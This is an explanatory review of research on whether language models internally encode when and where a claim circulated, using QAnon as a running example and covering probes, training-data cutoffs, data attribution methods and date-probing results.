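# Do language models represent when and where a claim was circulating?

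## What it would mean for a model to know a claim's date and source

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Nearly all the text it learns from was written by particular people at a particular time for a particular audience, but developers usually train it without labels for the author, date or audience. It is an open question whether a model's internal states still record when a claim circulated and who circulated it, and whether such a record could make the model's answers more truthful. A claim here is a statement that can be true or false, regardless of its wording. Its provenance is when it circulated and which outlets or communities circulated it.

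The QAnon conspiracy theory is a good running example because researchers can date its start to the day. On October 28, 2017, an anonymous user with the nickname "Q" posted on /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, in a thread titled "Calm before the Storm". *The Gospel According to Q* (2021) reports that Q claimed to be a government insider with "Q level" security clearance. The first post announced that Hillary Clinton was about to be arrested. No arrest followed, but readers built on this and later posts a theory that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers. Q soon moved to another forum, 8chan (later 8kun), while supporters ran websites that collected the posts, which they called "drops", and a handful of users spread links to those sites across Reddit. Much of the content was older than Q. Pizzagate, a story about child abuse at a Washington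 pizzeria, dates from 2016, and 4chan users were already predicting mass military tribunals before Q appeared.

### Five dates

In 2016, a forerunner of Q who posted as "HLIAnon" spread the claim that Princess Diana was murdered after trying to stop the September 11 attacks. The claim's event date, when the thing it describes happened, is 1997, the year Diana died. Its circulation date, when people were stating or sharing it, is 2016. Extracting "1997" from a model therefore doesn't show that the model represents when the claim was circulating.

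In news, the date a text was written is hard to separate from the date it is about, since people mostly write about events in the week they happen. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two dates in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, then use embeddings (lists of numbers that a model outputs for a whole text) to put State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 in chronological order. For each speech, both dates are the year of delivery, so a correct ordering cannot show which date the embeddings carry. Their second dataset, five years of a newspaper's world news, has much the same problem.

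A claim can also have a period in which it was true. "Donald Trump is president" was true from January 2017 to January 2021 and became true again in January 2025, but plenty of people have stated it outside those years. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses facts of this sort, such as who governs a state or coaches a team, with a start and an end date for each holder. The Diana claim has a circulation date even though there is no period in which it was true.

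The other two dates belong to the model. One is when in training the model encountered a claim. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small model on six batches of facts in sequence and found traces of that order inside it. Training order need not follow the calendar, so a post from 2017 can appear in the last hour of training. The other date is the year the model treats as the present. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured it by giving models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checking whether the most likely next verb was in the past tense. A model can correctly treat 2023 as the present without representing when people believed in Q.

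### Three senses of "where"

"Where" can mean a geographic location, an outlet or a community. The location a claim is about can also differ from the locations where people repeat it. QAnon was a theory about Washington, but one of the two 4chan moderators who helped bring it to a wider audience in November 2017 was South African. *No Calm in The Storm* (2021) lists 62 QAnon sites with a focus outside the United States, and one collection of Q's posts was available in nine languages.

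An outlet is a site or publication, and a community is a group of writers who share a venue or an outlook. When Q's followers moved from 4chan to 8chan to 8kun, the outlet changed but the community largely stayed the same. Reddit, by contrast, is one outlet with thousands of communities. *Soros, Child Sacrifices, and 5G* (2021) compared how several Reddit communities and Twitter discussed the same conspiracy claims. On average, the language of Reddit's conspiracy-oriented forums was the least similar to the rest. In a representative post on the general forum r/AskReddit, a user asked whether it was true that Trump was born in Pakistan, while users of the conspiracy forums discussed such claims in a more investigative way.

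If communities word the same claim differently, the wording alone can reveal the community. In a test of a model, a classifier that uses only the text might then do as well as one that uses the model's internal activations.

### Two routes to provenance

A model could learn to link QAnon with 4chan in 2017 from newspapers, encyclopedias and academic papers that explicitly say it began there. It could then repeat this fact as it would repeat the capital of France. It could also learn the link from the original posts, where certain claims, phrases and names kept appearing together, even if no sentence gave the date or the board.

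If a chatbot correctly answers that QAnon started on 4chan in October 2017, this is weak evidence for the second route, because the first is enough to explain it. The second route matters most for claims that nobody ever wrote about, which make up most of what circulates on forums. Krasheninnikov and colleagues addressed a related problem by replacing the names of famous people with random strings, so that the model couldn't use anything from its earlier training. Asking about a 2017 rumour that no journalist covered would similarly help rule out the first route.

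Psychologists who study source monitoring, the way people work out where a memory came from, describe something closer to the second route. *Memory Traces* (Chauvet, 2024) summarises their view that people usually infer a memory's source from its qualities rather than retrieve a label that names it. Chauvet also gave a 7-billion-parameter model lists of words to remember within a chat, with associated or rhyming words as cues, and took the results as a sign that such models keep little information about origins. The test used sixteen words in a chat, so it is weak evidence about what a model retains from its training text.

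### Why prediction rewards guessing who is writing

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model sees a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts itself so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Nobody asks it to identify the writer. It still pays to do so, because different writers continue the same text differently:

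P(next | text so far) = Σ over writers of P(next | writer, text so far) × P(writer | text so far)

A model that predicts well has to behave as though it had worked out the last term. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows this with a small experiment, using an invented encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a string of ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles and trained a small network (an LSTM, an older design than today's models) to predict them, without giving it any information about who wrote each one.

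Andreas used a linear probe to examine the network's internal state. As a network processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A linear probe is one of the simplest models one can fit to activations. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. The researcher chooses the weights using examples with known answers, then tests the probe on new examples. Andreas's probe used the activations at the fifth token of each article and predicted the type of author correctly 98 percent of the time.

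That is close to the best any method could do, so the network had kept nearly everything the text revealed about its author. If the two sets of propositions are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, then after five propositions an ideal reader would misclassify only articles by O-type authors who happened to draw all five from the same set. This happens with one O-type article in 16, or one article in 48 overall, so the highest possible accuracy is 97.9 percent.

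A probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time.

Andreas makes the argument about writers, but it carries over to dates fairly directly. Someone writing on /pol/ in November 2017 was likely to follow a mention of Clinton with different words from someone writing there in 2015, and a model that can tell the two apart will predict both better. It is less clear how much a claim reveals about its date and source when it stands alone in neutral wording. In the toy encyclopedia, on the same assumptions, one A-type proposition rules out the B-type authors and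 makes an A-type author twice as likely as an O-type one. But real claims are also repeated by debunkers and by people who are only asking about them, so the link between a claim and the community that first believed it could easily disappear.

### Decodable, used, reportable

A model could "represent" a claim's date in at least three senses. The date may be decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the model's activations. It may be causally used, meaning that changing the relevant activations changes what the model writes. Or it may be reportable, meaning that the model gives the right date when asked.

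Philosophers and neuroscientists have long argued over the first two. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts their positions into three levels: a state carries information, it carries useful information or has it in a usable format, or the system uses it. The lowest level is easy to meet. The text of a claim is a clue to its date, and activations are computed from the text, so they are bound to carry some information about the date. Requiring that a linear probe can read the date is a stricter test, since later layers could plausibly also use a date that a weighted sum can read off. The lowest level also can't account for mistakes. A model that placed QAnon in 2020 because it had read mostly late coverage would be misrepresenting the date, but correlation alone gives no grounds for calling that an error. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025),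 the philosopher Harding's definition requires both that activations carry information about a feature and that the system use that information to perform the task.

In practice, one of the three can hold without the others. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) warn that their probes for places and dates do not by themselves show that the model uses the information the probes find. Their latitude probe, for instance, could have been combining separate signals for "is in France" or "is in Peru", with the probe itself supplying each country's latitude. A probe for circulation dates could similarly detect the names "Trump" and "Clinton" and output 2017. They therefore also held a single neuron at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film or book. Yonatan Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) makes the general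 point that what follows from a successful probe is "less obvious" than the success itself.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found a case where information is present in a model but barely affects its output. In parts of Mistral-7B's network, the distances between demographic groups correlated with the distances between those groups' real survey answers, at up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2 percent of their error.

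A model can represent information and still fail to report it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes with a model's stated answers on which capabilities a query requires. In 29.6 percent of queries, the probes got all three labels right and the stated answer did not; the reverse happened in 3.6 percent. A model can also report one thing and act on another. When van Adrichem and colleagues told models in the prompt that it was some other year, the models stated that year in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year implied by their verb tense changed to match in 1.7 percent. Asking a chatbot when a claim was circulating is therefore a poor substitute for examining its internal representations, whatever it answers.

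### The missing test, and why truthfulness is at stake

No study seems to have taken claims with known circulation dates and communities, removed the wording that gives these away, and tested whether both can be recovered from a model's activations. Four further searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such test, though they would have missed one published only on a blog or forum. Several papers have titles that suggest this topic. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) examines whether an answer draws on the prompt or on what the model learned in training, and *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) concerns where information came from within a conversation. Neither covers when or where a claim was circulating.

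Language models learn falsehoods along with everything else. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) found that larger models produced more conspiracy theories, and that models also produced more of them when their output was made less random. A model that repeats such a claim has at least learned its content. If it has also learned where and when the claim circulated, for example on one anonymous board for a few months, then that information might be available to the model, or to someone monitoring it, when it answers.

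Some evidence suggests that information about time can help in this way. Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. In a simulation where a checker could verify only a fifth of the answers, using the probe's scores to choose which ones to check caught 63 percent of the outdated facts. Using the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer caught 45 percent, and using a baseline built on how volatile the facts were caught 49 percent. The probe's direction in the activations was also nearly perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, so the probe detected something that a check on the model's confidence would miss.

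An outdated fact is easier to identify as false than a conspiracy theory. Once a governor has left office, the old answer is wrong, and the date is enough to show it. Knowing that a claim started on /pol/ doesn't show that it is false, since anonymous boards sometimes carry true reports, just as newspapers sometimes print false ones. The source could at most make the claim more or less likely to be true, by an amount that depends on how reliable that source had been on that kind of claim.

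## Finding when and where a claim appears in the training data

To test whether a model represents a claim's date and community, researchers need to know which documents in the training data contain the claim, when people wrote them and where they posted them. Researchers have reconstructed much of QAnon's history by hand. But a model learns from whichever copies of that history reached its training data, and those copies can carry quite different dates and web addresses from the originals.

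### What a web crawl keeps

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly downloads a large sample of the web and publishes each batch as a "dump". It saves each page with its web address and download time. Developers then strip out menus and formatting, filter the pages, remove duplicates and train on what is left. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes three widely used datasets. C4, at about 750 gigabytes, is a heavily filtered version of a single dump from April 2019. RefinedWeb draws on dumps from 2008 to February 2023. The Pile combines 22 smaller datasets, among them some Common Crawl text and a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which its makers included three times.

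A page's address and download time are poor substitutes for the labels a test needs. The download time shows only that the text existed by that day. The author, posting date and thread are available only if they appear in the extracted text, where nothing marks them as metadata. The address is more useful because it identifies the outlet and, on many news sites, includes the publication date. On a forum, though, one page can hold posts by dozens of users. Q's posts are especially hard to place because a crawler may have found them on one of the supporters' sites that collected "drops", in which case neither the address nor the download time would point to /pol/ in October 2017.

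Archives built for research keep more information about when and where a text was posted. *Among Us* (Corso, Russo and colleagues, 2025) studies how conspiracy theorists write, using a public Reddit archive that records the user, forum and date of each comment. The study drew 25.7 million comments from the forum r/conspiracy, from its creation in January 2008 to the end of 2023. The archive leaves out comments that users or moderators deleted, which is a real gap for this subject. Still, a researcher could take a claim's dates from such an archive and check separately whether the same posts are in the training data.

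### Old text in new crawls

Developers usually publish one knowledge cutoff for a model. Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the idea of an "effective cutoff", which can differ from one source of text to another. They collected the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles and saved a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various models predicted each version, using perplexity:

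perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Each month's score is the average perplexity over all the articles, excluding the highest and lowest 2.5 percent. The month with the lowest score is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

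For models trained on the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the data. For RedPajama, it gave a date in mid-2019, even though the training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. To find out why, Cheng, Marone and colleagues indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data, searched for text resembling the 5,000 articles and matched each hit to the closest monthly version. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

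One reason is that a crawler saves whatever is online on the day it visits, including pages that nobody has edited for years and old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. RefinedWeb excludes every page from wikipedia.org, yet a model trained only on RefinedWeb was best at predicting Wikipedia articles as they stood around January 2020.

The other reason is that deduplication often fails. C4's makers kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but two documents that differed only in spacing both stayed in. Software that looks for identical text also keeps both the 2017 and 2019 versions of an article if a few sentences changed between them. Old versions therefore pile up, while the newest one typically appears once. Removing duplicates can also move a model's effective cutoff earlier. This happened when the Pile's developers removed the two extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia,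 and models trained on the result no longer had a sharp minimum at that date.

The term "effective cutoff" is a little misleading, because it is the date of the version that a model predicts best. A model with an effective cutoff in 2019 may still contain plenty of information about 2022. The more important finding for dating claims is that a crawl's date is a poor guide to when people wrote the text in it. The researchers could establish this only because the training data was public. They ran the same method on closed models but could not verify the results, as one of them explains in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025).

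Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated training cutoffs in *LLMLagBench* from models' answers alone, a method that also works for closed models. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025, checked them by hand, and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the events, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The same language model scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and the researchers used an algorithm to look for dates when the average score dropped abruptly.

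The measured cutoff was sometimes far from the stated one. OpenAI gave July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's scores fell in September 2023, and when asked, the model itself gave September 2021. For Grok-4, xAI's stated date of November 2024 matched the measurement, while the model's own answer was a year too early. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops. Its average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that separate stages of training may explain the two drops. A simpler explanation could account for part of the early one: when developers collect their data, people have had less time to write about recent events than about older ones. Refusals complicate matters further, because a model may have learned to decline questions about events it has in fact read about. (The tense of the verbs a model predicts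 gives yet another estimate of its cutoff.)

Even a carefully measured cutoff gives only the latest possible date for a claim. For example, QAnon in 2017 and a rumour from 2009 both fall before the cutoff of every model mentioned here, so the cutoff can't be used to tell their dates apart.

### How later coverage spreads a claim's dates

Most documents that contain a well-known false claim were probably written by people who didn't believe it. *Who said it, and Why?* (Zhang, Ives and Roth, 2020) traces the rumour that Facebook was about to charge its users. In September 2014 a fake news site, National Report, published an invented story that the fee would be $2.99 a month from November 1. Other sites repeated it, Facebook denied it on its help pages, and fact-checkers explained it. A local news site later reported that the hoax was going around "once again". Another fact-checker, Hoax Slayer,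 dated the message to 2012. These pages all contain the claim, but they have different dates and outlets, and several contradict it.

Zhang and colleagues propose representing such a history as a claim provenance graph. Each node pairs a source with its statement. An arrow runs from an earlier statement to a later one it influenced, and its label shows whether the later statement quotes the earlier one, paraphrases it, follows from it or was prompted by it (for example, to contradict it). Their software builds the graph by searching for related sentences, identifying who made each statement and classifying the links. It searches only pages published before the document under study, so it needs publication dates, which crawled text often lacks. The researchers say they have not solved the problem, but the graph is a good description of what a full answer would look like because it distinguishes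 the person who started a rumour from the journalist who debunked it.

The effect on a claim's dates can be large. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a training dataset contain the claim that a government insider with "Q level" clearance was posting secrets on 4chan. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Year of writing | Posts by believers | News and debunking | Encyclopedias and research | Total |
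|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| 2018 | 90 | 70 | 5 | 165 |
| 2019 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 130 |
| 2020 | 110 | 190 | 30 | 330 |
| 2021 | 30 | 140 | 40 | 210 |
| 2022 | 10 | 45 | 25 | 80 |
| 2023 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 50 |
| All years | 335 | 535 | 130 | 1,000 |

In this example, only 3.5 percent of the documents date from 2017, the year the claim began, and the average date is around the middle of 2020. A probe that output "2020" would therefore match the training text but not the claim's origin. Believers wrote only a third of the documents, so it would also be reasonable for a model to associate the claim with newspapers. If the dataset were C4 alone, everything after April 2019 would be missing and every remaining document would have the same download date. A test therefore has to specify in advance whether the right answer is the first date, the period with the most documents or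 the whole distribution, and whether to count documents debunking the claim.

### The same claim in other words

Finding all 1,000 documents is hard because people word the same claim differently. Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026), in *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, studied 446,829 posts about Covid-19 conspiracy theories on Twitter (now X) from January 2020 to November 2022. They converted each post to an embedding, linked any two posts with an embedding similarity above 0.88, and treated each group of linked posts as one claim. Two posts could be in the same group through a chain of intermediate posts without being very similar themselves, and the similarity of such pairs fell steadily as the time between them grew, over about 100 days.

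Claims whose wording drifted in their first 24 hours lasted 27 percent longer than claims that spread without drift, after adjusting for the number of posts, likes, reposts and followers. Drift was measured only on the first day because long-lived claims have more time to change. The drift may not have caused the longer life, since a claim that appeals to many kinds of people would probably be reworded more and repeated for longer.

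In the posts that Cheng, Quelle and Hale read closely, people tended to simplify a claim or bend it towards their own views. One post referred to "people who proclaim" something, and a later post in the same group called it the "biggest hoax in history". The earlier research that Cheng, Quelle and Hale review shows larger changes. Stories that Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory were first about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and later about a laboratory in Winnipeg and the US Army's Fort Detrick. By the definition used here these are three claims, because one could be true and the others false, and each should have its own dates. A search that grouped them would date the Fort Detrick story too early.

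The community matters as well as the date. Corso and colleagues tested whether people who had commented on r/conspiracy also write differently on 22 of Reddit's largest general forums, whatever the topic. They described each user by 110 measures of vocabulary, averaged over at least 20 comments in one forum, and trained a separate classifier for each forum. Half of the users in each test had been active on r/conspiracy, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers' median accuracy was 87 percent, compared with 60 percent when they repeated the test with users of r/AskReddit, a general question forum.

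However, a single classifier for all the forums did worse than the separate ones, by up to 17 percentage points. Conspiracy theorists evidently adapt their language to the forum, so a language model would have to learn the differences between forums to recognise such a writer. It would also usually need more than one sentence, since the 87 percent comes from averages over many comments.

### Searching for exact text

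Data attribution methods identify which training documents support or influenced a model's output. The simplest approach is to search the training data for the same words as the output. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2)'s OLMo models, whose training data is public. It searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer.

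The speed comes from a suffix array, a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase end up next to each other in this list, so the program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, much as one looks up a word in a dictionary. With 4.6 trillion positions this takes only about 42 halvings. The number of adjacent entries is also the number of times that the phrase occurs. OLMoTrace then works in five steps:

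1. It finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones. To do this it multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a stretch and prefers the lowest results, which favours long stretches with rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
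4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words and gives rare words more weight.

In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace displayed web pages containing the same words. For most pretraining documents, a user can open the text and see the web address, so searching for a claim like QAnon's would quickly give a list of outlets. OLMoTrace's limit of ten documents is enough for checking a fact, but a histogram needs every match, so a researcher would have to query the underlying index directly.

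Rewording is a harder problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a more flexible method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that many unrelated files also contained. Replacing "Hillary Clinton" with "HRC" would break up a match for a claim in the same way. Researchers can search for many wordings of a claim, but only the ones they think of.

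A match also doesn't explain why the model wrote what it wrote. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that exact matches can't explain how a model combined several sources into one answer.

### Estimating which documents changed the model

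Influence functions are an attempt to measure causes. Ideally one would train the model again without a certain document and see what changed, but nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the usual approximation. Let θ stand for all the model's weights, L(z, θ) for its loss (its prediction error) on document z, and θ* for the weights that minimise the average loss over N training documents. Now add a document z with a small weight ε and minimise again:

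θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

As ε rises from zero, the best weights start to move at the rate

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss on z increases fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights towards predicting z better. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss on the training data curves in each direction, and its inverse shrinks any movement that would spoil the predictions for other documents. Finally, choose a quantity f to explain, such as the log-probability the model assigns to a claim. The influence of z on f is

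influence = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying this by 1/N estimates the effect of adding one copy of the document, and multiplying by −1/N estimates the effect of removing one.

A model with a single weight shows that the formula is sensible. Suppose the weight estimates the average of 100 numbers, and the loss is half the squared error. If the average is 10, the formula predicts that adding a 101st number, 30, will raise the estimate by 20/100, or 0.2. Recomputing the average gives a rise of 0.198.

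The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which doesn't happen in practice with language models. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their estimates more narrowly, as the effect of nudging the finished model towards a document while keeping its weights and outputs close to their current values. They also had to approximate H and could search only a fraction of the training data, but they applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

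They found that influence was spread over many documents, so a typical output had no single source. Influence was also surprisingly sensitive to word order, falling to nearly zero when a training text had the key phrases in the opposite order to the query. A page that mentions 4chan before QAnon might therefore have almost no measured influence on a sentence that mentions QAnon first.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, later searched a model's whole pretraining dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and compared methods for tracing 5,415 facts to passages among all 365 million in the dataset. For each fact, they checked whether a method's top ten passages included one that states it. They also trained the model for one further step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability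 of the correct answer rose.

BM25, which does not use the model, found a passage stating the fact in 84.5 percent of cases, while TrackStar, the paper's version of influence functions, did so in 51.5 percent. But the passages TrackStar found raised the probability of the answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for those from BM25. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar chose.

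So the document that states a fact is often not the one that influences the model most, partly because a model can guess an answer from general patterns. When Chang and colleagues asked where a man called Alemayehu Shumye died, the most influential passage for the correct answer, Addis Ababa, was about a different man called Alemayehu. The name alone makes Ethiopia likely. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one of the most influential passages said only that he was born in Amsterdam.

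Another part of the explanation is that the model learned some facts early. Once it predicts a fact well, further documents stating that fact barely change the weights, so their gradients at the end of training are small. Some results are also noise. For example, the top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit was an advertisement for a comedy podcast. The mismatch between the passages that state a fact and those that influence the model's prediction of it was smaller for larger models and later in training, but it didn't disappear.

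The average date of the most influential documents might therefore be earlier than the claim itself. For example, pages about "HLIAnon", a forerunner of Q from 2016, could well make a model more likely to say that Q was a government insider.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence functions on a smaller scale by retraining models. They trained pairs of models, one with and one without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the same sentences highly. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

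How documents are ranked also depends on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared twelve methods based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or shared words. The rankings agreed moderately well between methods of the same type but poorly between types.

### A test with known sources

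When a model learns a fact from real text, nobody knows for certain which document it came from. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. Their FakeWiki dataset contains 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist. They further pretrained nine existing models on these articles, asked each model short questions about them, and tested whether methods could identify the article that supported each answer.

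Li and colleagues made the task hard on purpose. They paired each article with paraphrases, which counted as correct, and with "anti-documents", which covered the same topic in nearly the same words but lacked the facts needed for the answer. They also asked questions in five ways: plainly, with words swapped, as part of a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, or indirectly. On average, the best of eleven ordinary search methods put a correct article in its top ten 37.3 percent of the time. A ranking model they trained for the task, using anti-documents as examples of wrong answers, reached 52.2 percent. The figures were 55.7 and 77.2 percent for plain questions, but 12.0 and 17.7 percent for indirect ones.

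The trained ranking model could use both activations and text embeddings, so its success doesn't show whether a model's activations point to the source document. Li and colleagues also tried a method with no such training. It compares a representation of the answer with the activations the model produces while reading each candidate article, and combines this comparison with a text search. This method scored 42.3 percent, but about 96 percent of the benefit of combining the two came from the text search. The activations helped most on questions with swapped words, adding about 7.5 points. This is modest evidence that activations can identify a source, and it concerns an article's content rather than its date or outlet.

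FakeWiki is also easier than real training data in that each fact has a single original article. A claim like QAnon's has thousands of sources, so a top-ten list would miss most of them even if every entry were correct.

### Adding up dates and addresses

None of these tools outputs a date or a community for a claim, but researchers could combine their results into a provenance profile: the share of a claim's documents that comes from each period and outlet. For a claim c, a period t and an outlet s,

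profile(t, s | c) = (total weight of documents from t and s that contain c) / (total weight of all documents that contain c)

To find when and where a claim appears in the training data, a researcher would list many wordings of it and search an open dataset for each. A search by meaning would help catch wordings missing from the list. A person or a model would then check whether each document contains the claim and whether the writer asserts it, denies it or only reports it. The researcher would get the outlet from the document's web address, and the date from the text, the address or a matching post in an archive such as Reddit's.

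How much each document should count depends on the purpose. A description of how people circulated the claim should count each original post once and ignore copies, while a description of what the model was trained on should count every copy as often as it appeared in training. If the training data in the illustrative example had included the encyclopedias and research three times, as the Pile does with Wikipedia, those documents would make up 31 percent of the total instead of 13 percent.

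A simple count of documents is a safer standard for judging a probe than a profile weighted by influence scores. The weighted profile would describe the documents that changed the model most, but it would include pages that never mention the claim and would vary with the method used to compute the scores. It could still serve as a second comparison, particularly where a probe's date differs from the count's.

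Some documents will have no date except the date they were crawled. An undated page about Q from C4, for example, must have been written between October 28, 2017, when Q first posted, and April 2019, when C4's pages were crawled. Its weight could be spread over those eighteen months, which is precise enough to distinguish QAnon from a rumour from 2009 but not from one from 2018.

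## How models encode the dates of events, people and headlines

The probes that researchers have built so far output a single date rather than a profile of dates and outlets. The best known are those of Gurnee and Tegmark, who tested Meta's Llama-2 models on three lists of dated items:

- 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, with the year of death
- 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, with the release date
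- 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020, with the publication date

They ran each name or headline through a model and saved the activations at its last token, for every layer. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations of each layer by ridge regression:

Ŵ = the W that minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

A is a table with one row per item and one column for each number in the activation (4,096 columns for the smallest model and 8,192 for the largest). Y lists the true dates, and W holds the probe's weights. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit chance patterns in the training examples. The penalty's strength, λ, was the value that worked best on examples not used for fitting.

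The researchers scored each probe on new items by R², the share of the variation in dates that its predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is an item's true date, ŷᵢ the predicted date and ȳ the average date. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always outputs the average date scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. These are the results at a layer 60 percent of the way through each model:

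| Model | Deaths of historical figures | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

R² depends on the range of dates, so the columns are not directly comparable. If the headlines fell evenly across the eleven years, always guessing the middle date would give a typical (root-mean-square) error of 3.2 years. An R² of 0.564 would reduce that to 2.1 years, and 0.746 to 1.6 years. For the historical figures, errors of a century are possible even with a higher R².

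Accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better throughout, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, an older family of models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. They also tried more flexible probes, small neural networks with 256 units, but these were little better than a weighted sum and sometimes worse, so a weighted sum recovers nearly all the date information that these probes could find.

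### How far the probes generalise

Like the latitude probe described earlier, a date probe could be combining separate signals, such as "is from 2014" and "is from 2015". To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on headlines from every year but one and tested them on the missing year. They scored each headline by its proximity error, which is the share of headlines whose predicted dates are closer to its true date than its own predicted date is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose only from 0.182 to 0.200 when the test year was left out of training.

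This is evidence against a separate signal for every year, but not against signals that span multiple years. Stories about the Obama administration, for example, ran for several years, so a probe could place 2014 headlines sensibly by combining topics from the 2013 and 2015 headlines it was trained on. The researchers note that a hierarchy of overlapping signals would fit their results.

They also held out one type of item at a time, such as all books. The 70B model's error stayed at 0.149 for historical figures, but rose from 0.144 to 0.219 for headlines and from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books. Much of the increase for these works was probably a constant offset, since they were still ordered well and the songs, films and books on the list have different typical dates.

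The text around an item also affected accuracy. Putting ten random tokens before a name lowered accuracy by a surprisingly large amount, while explicitly asking for the date barely changed it. For headlines, only adding a full stop and probing the activations there, instead of at the last word, clearly helped. The model seems to gather some information about the whole sentence at the full stop, which makes it a good place to probe a claim.

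### Why headlines come closest to claims

Of the three results, the one for headlines is the closest to what a test of provenance needs, because a headline is usually a statement that can be true or false, and its label is the day a newspaper circulated it. The other two results use dates that belong to a person (year of death) or a work (release date).

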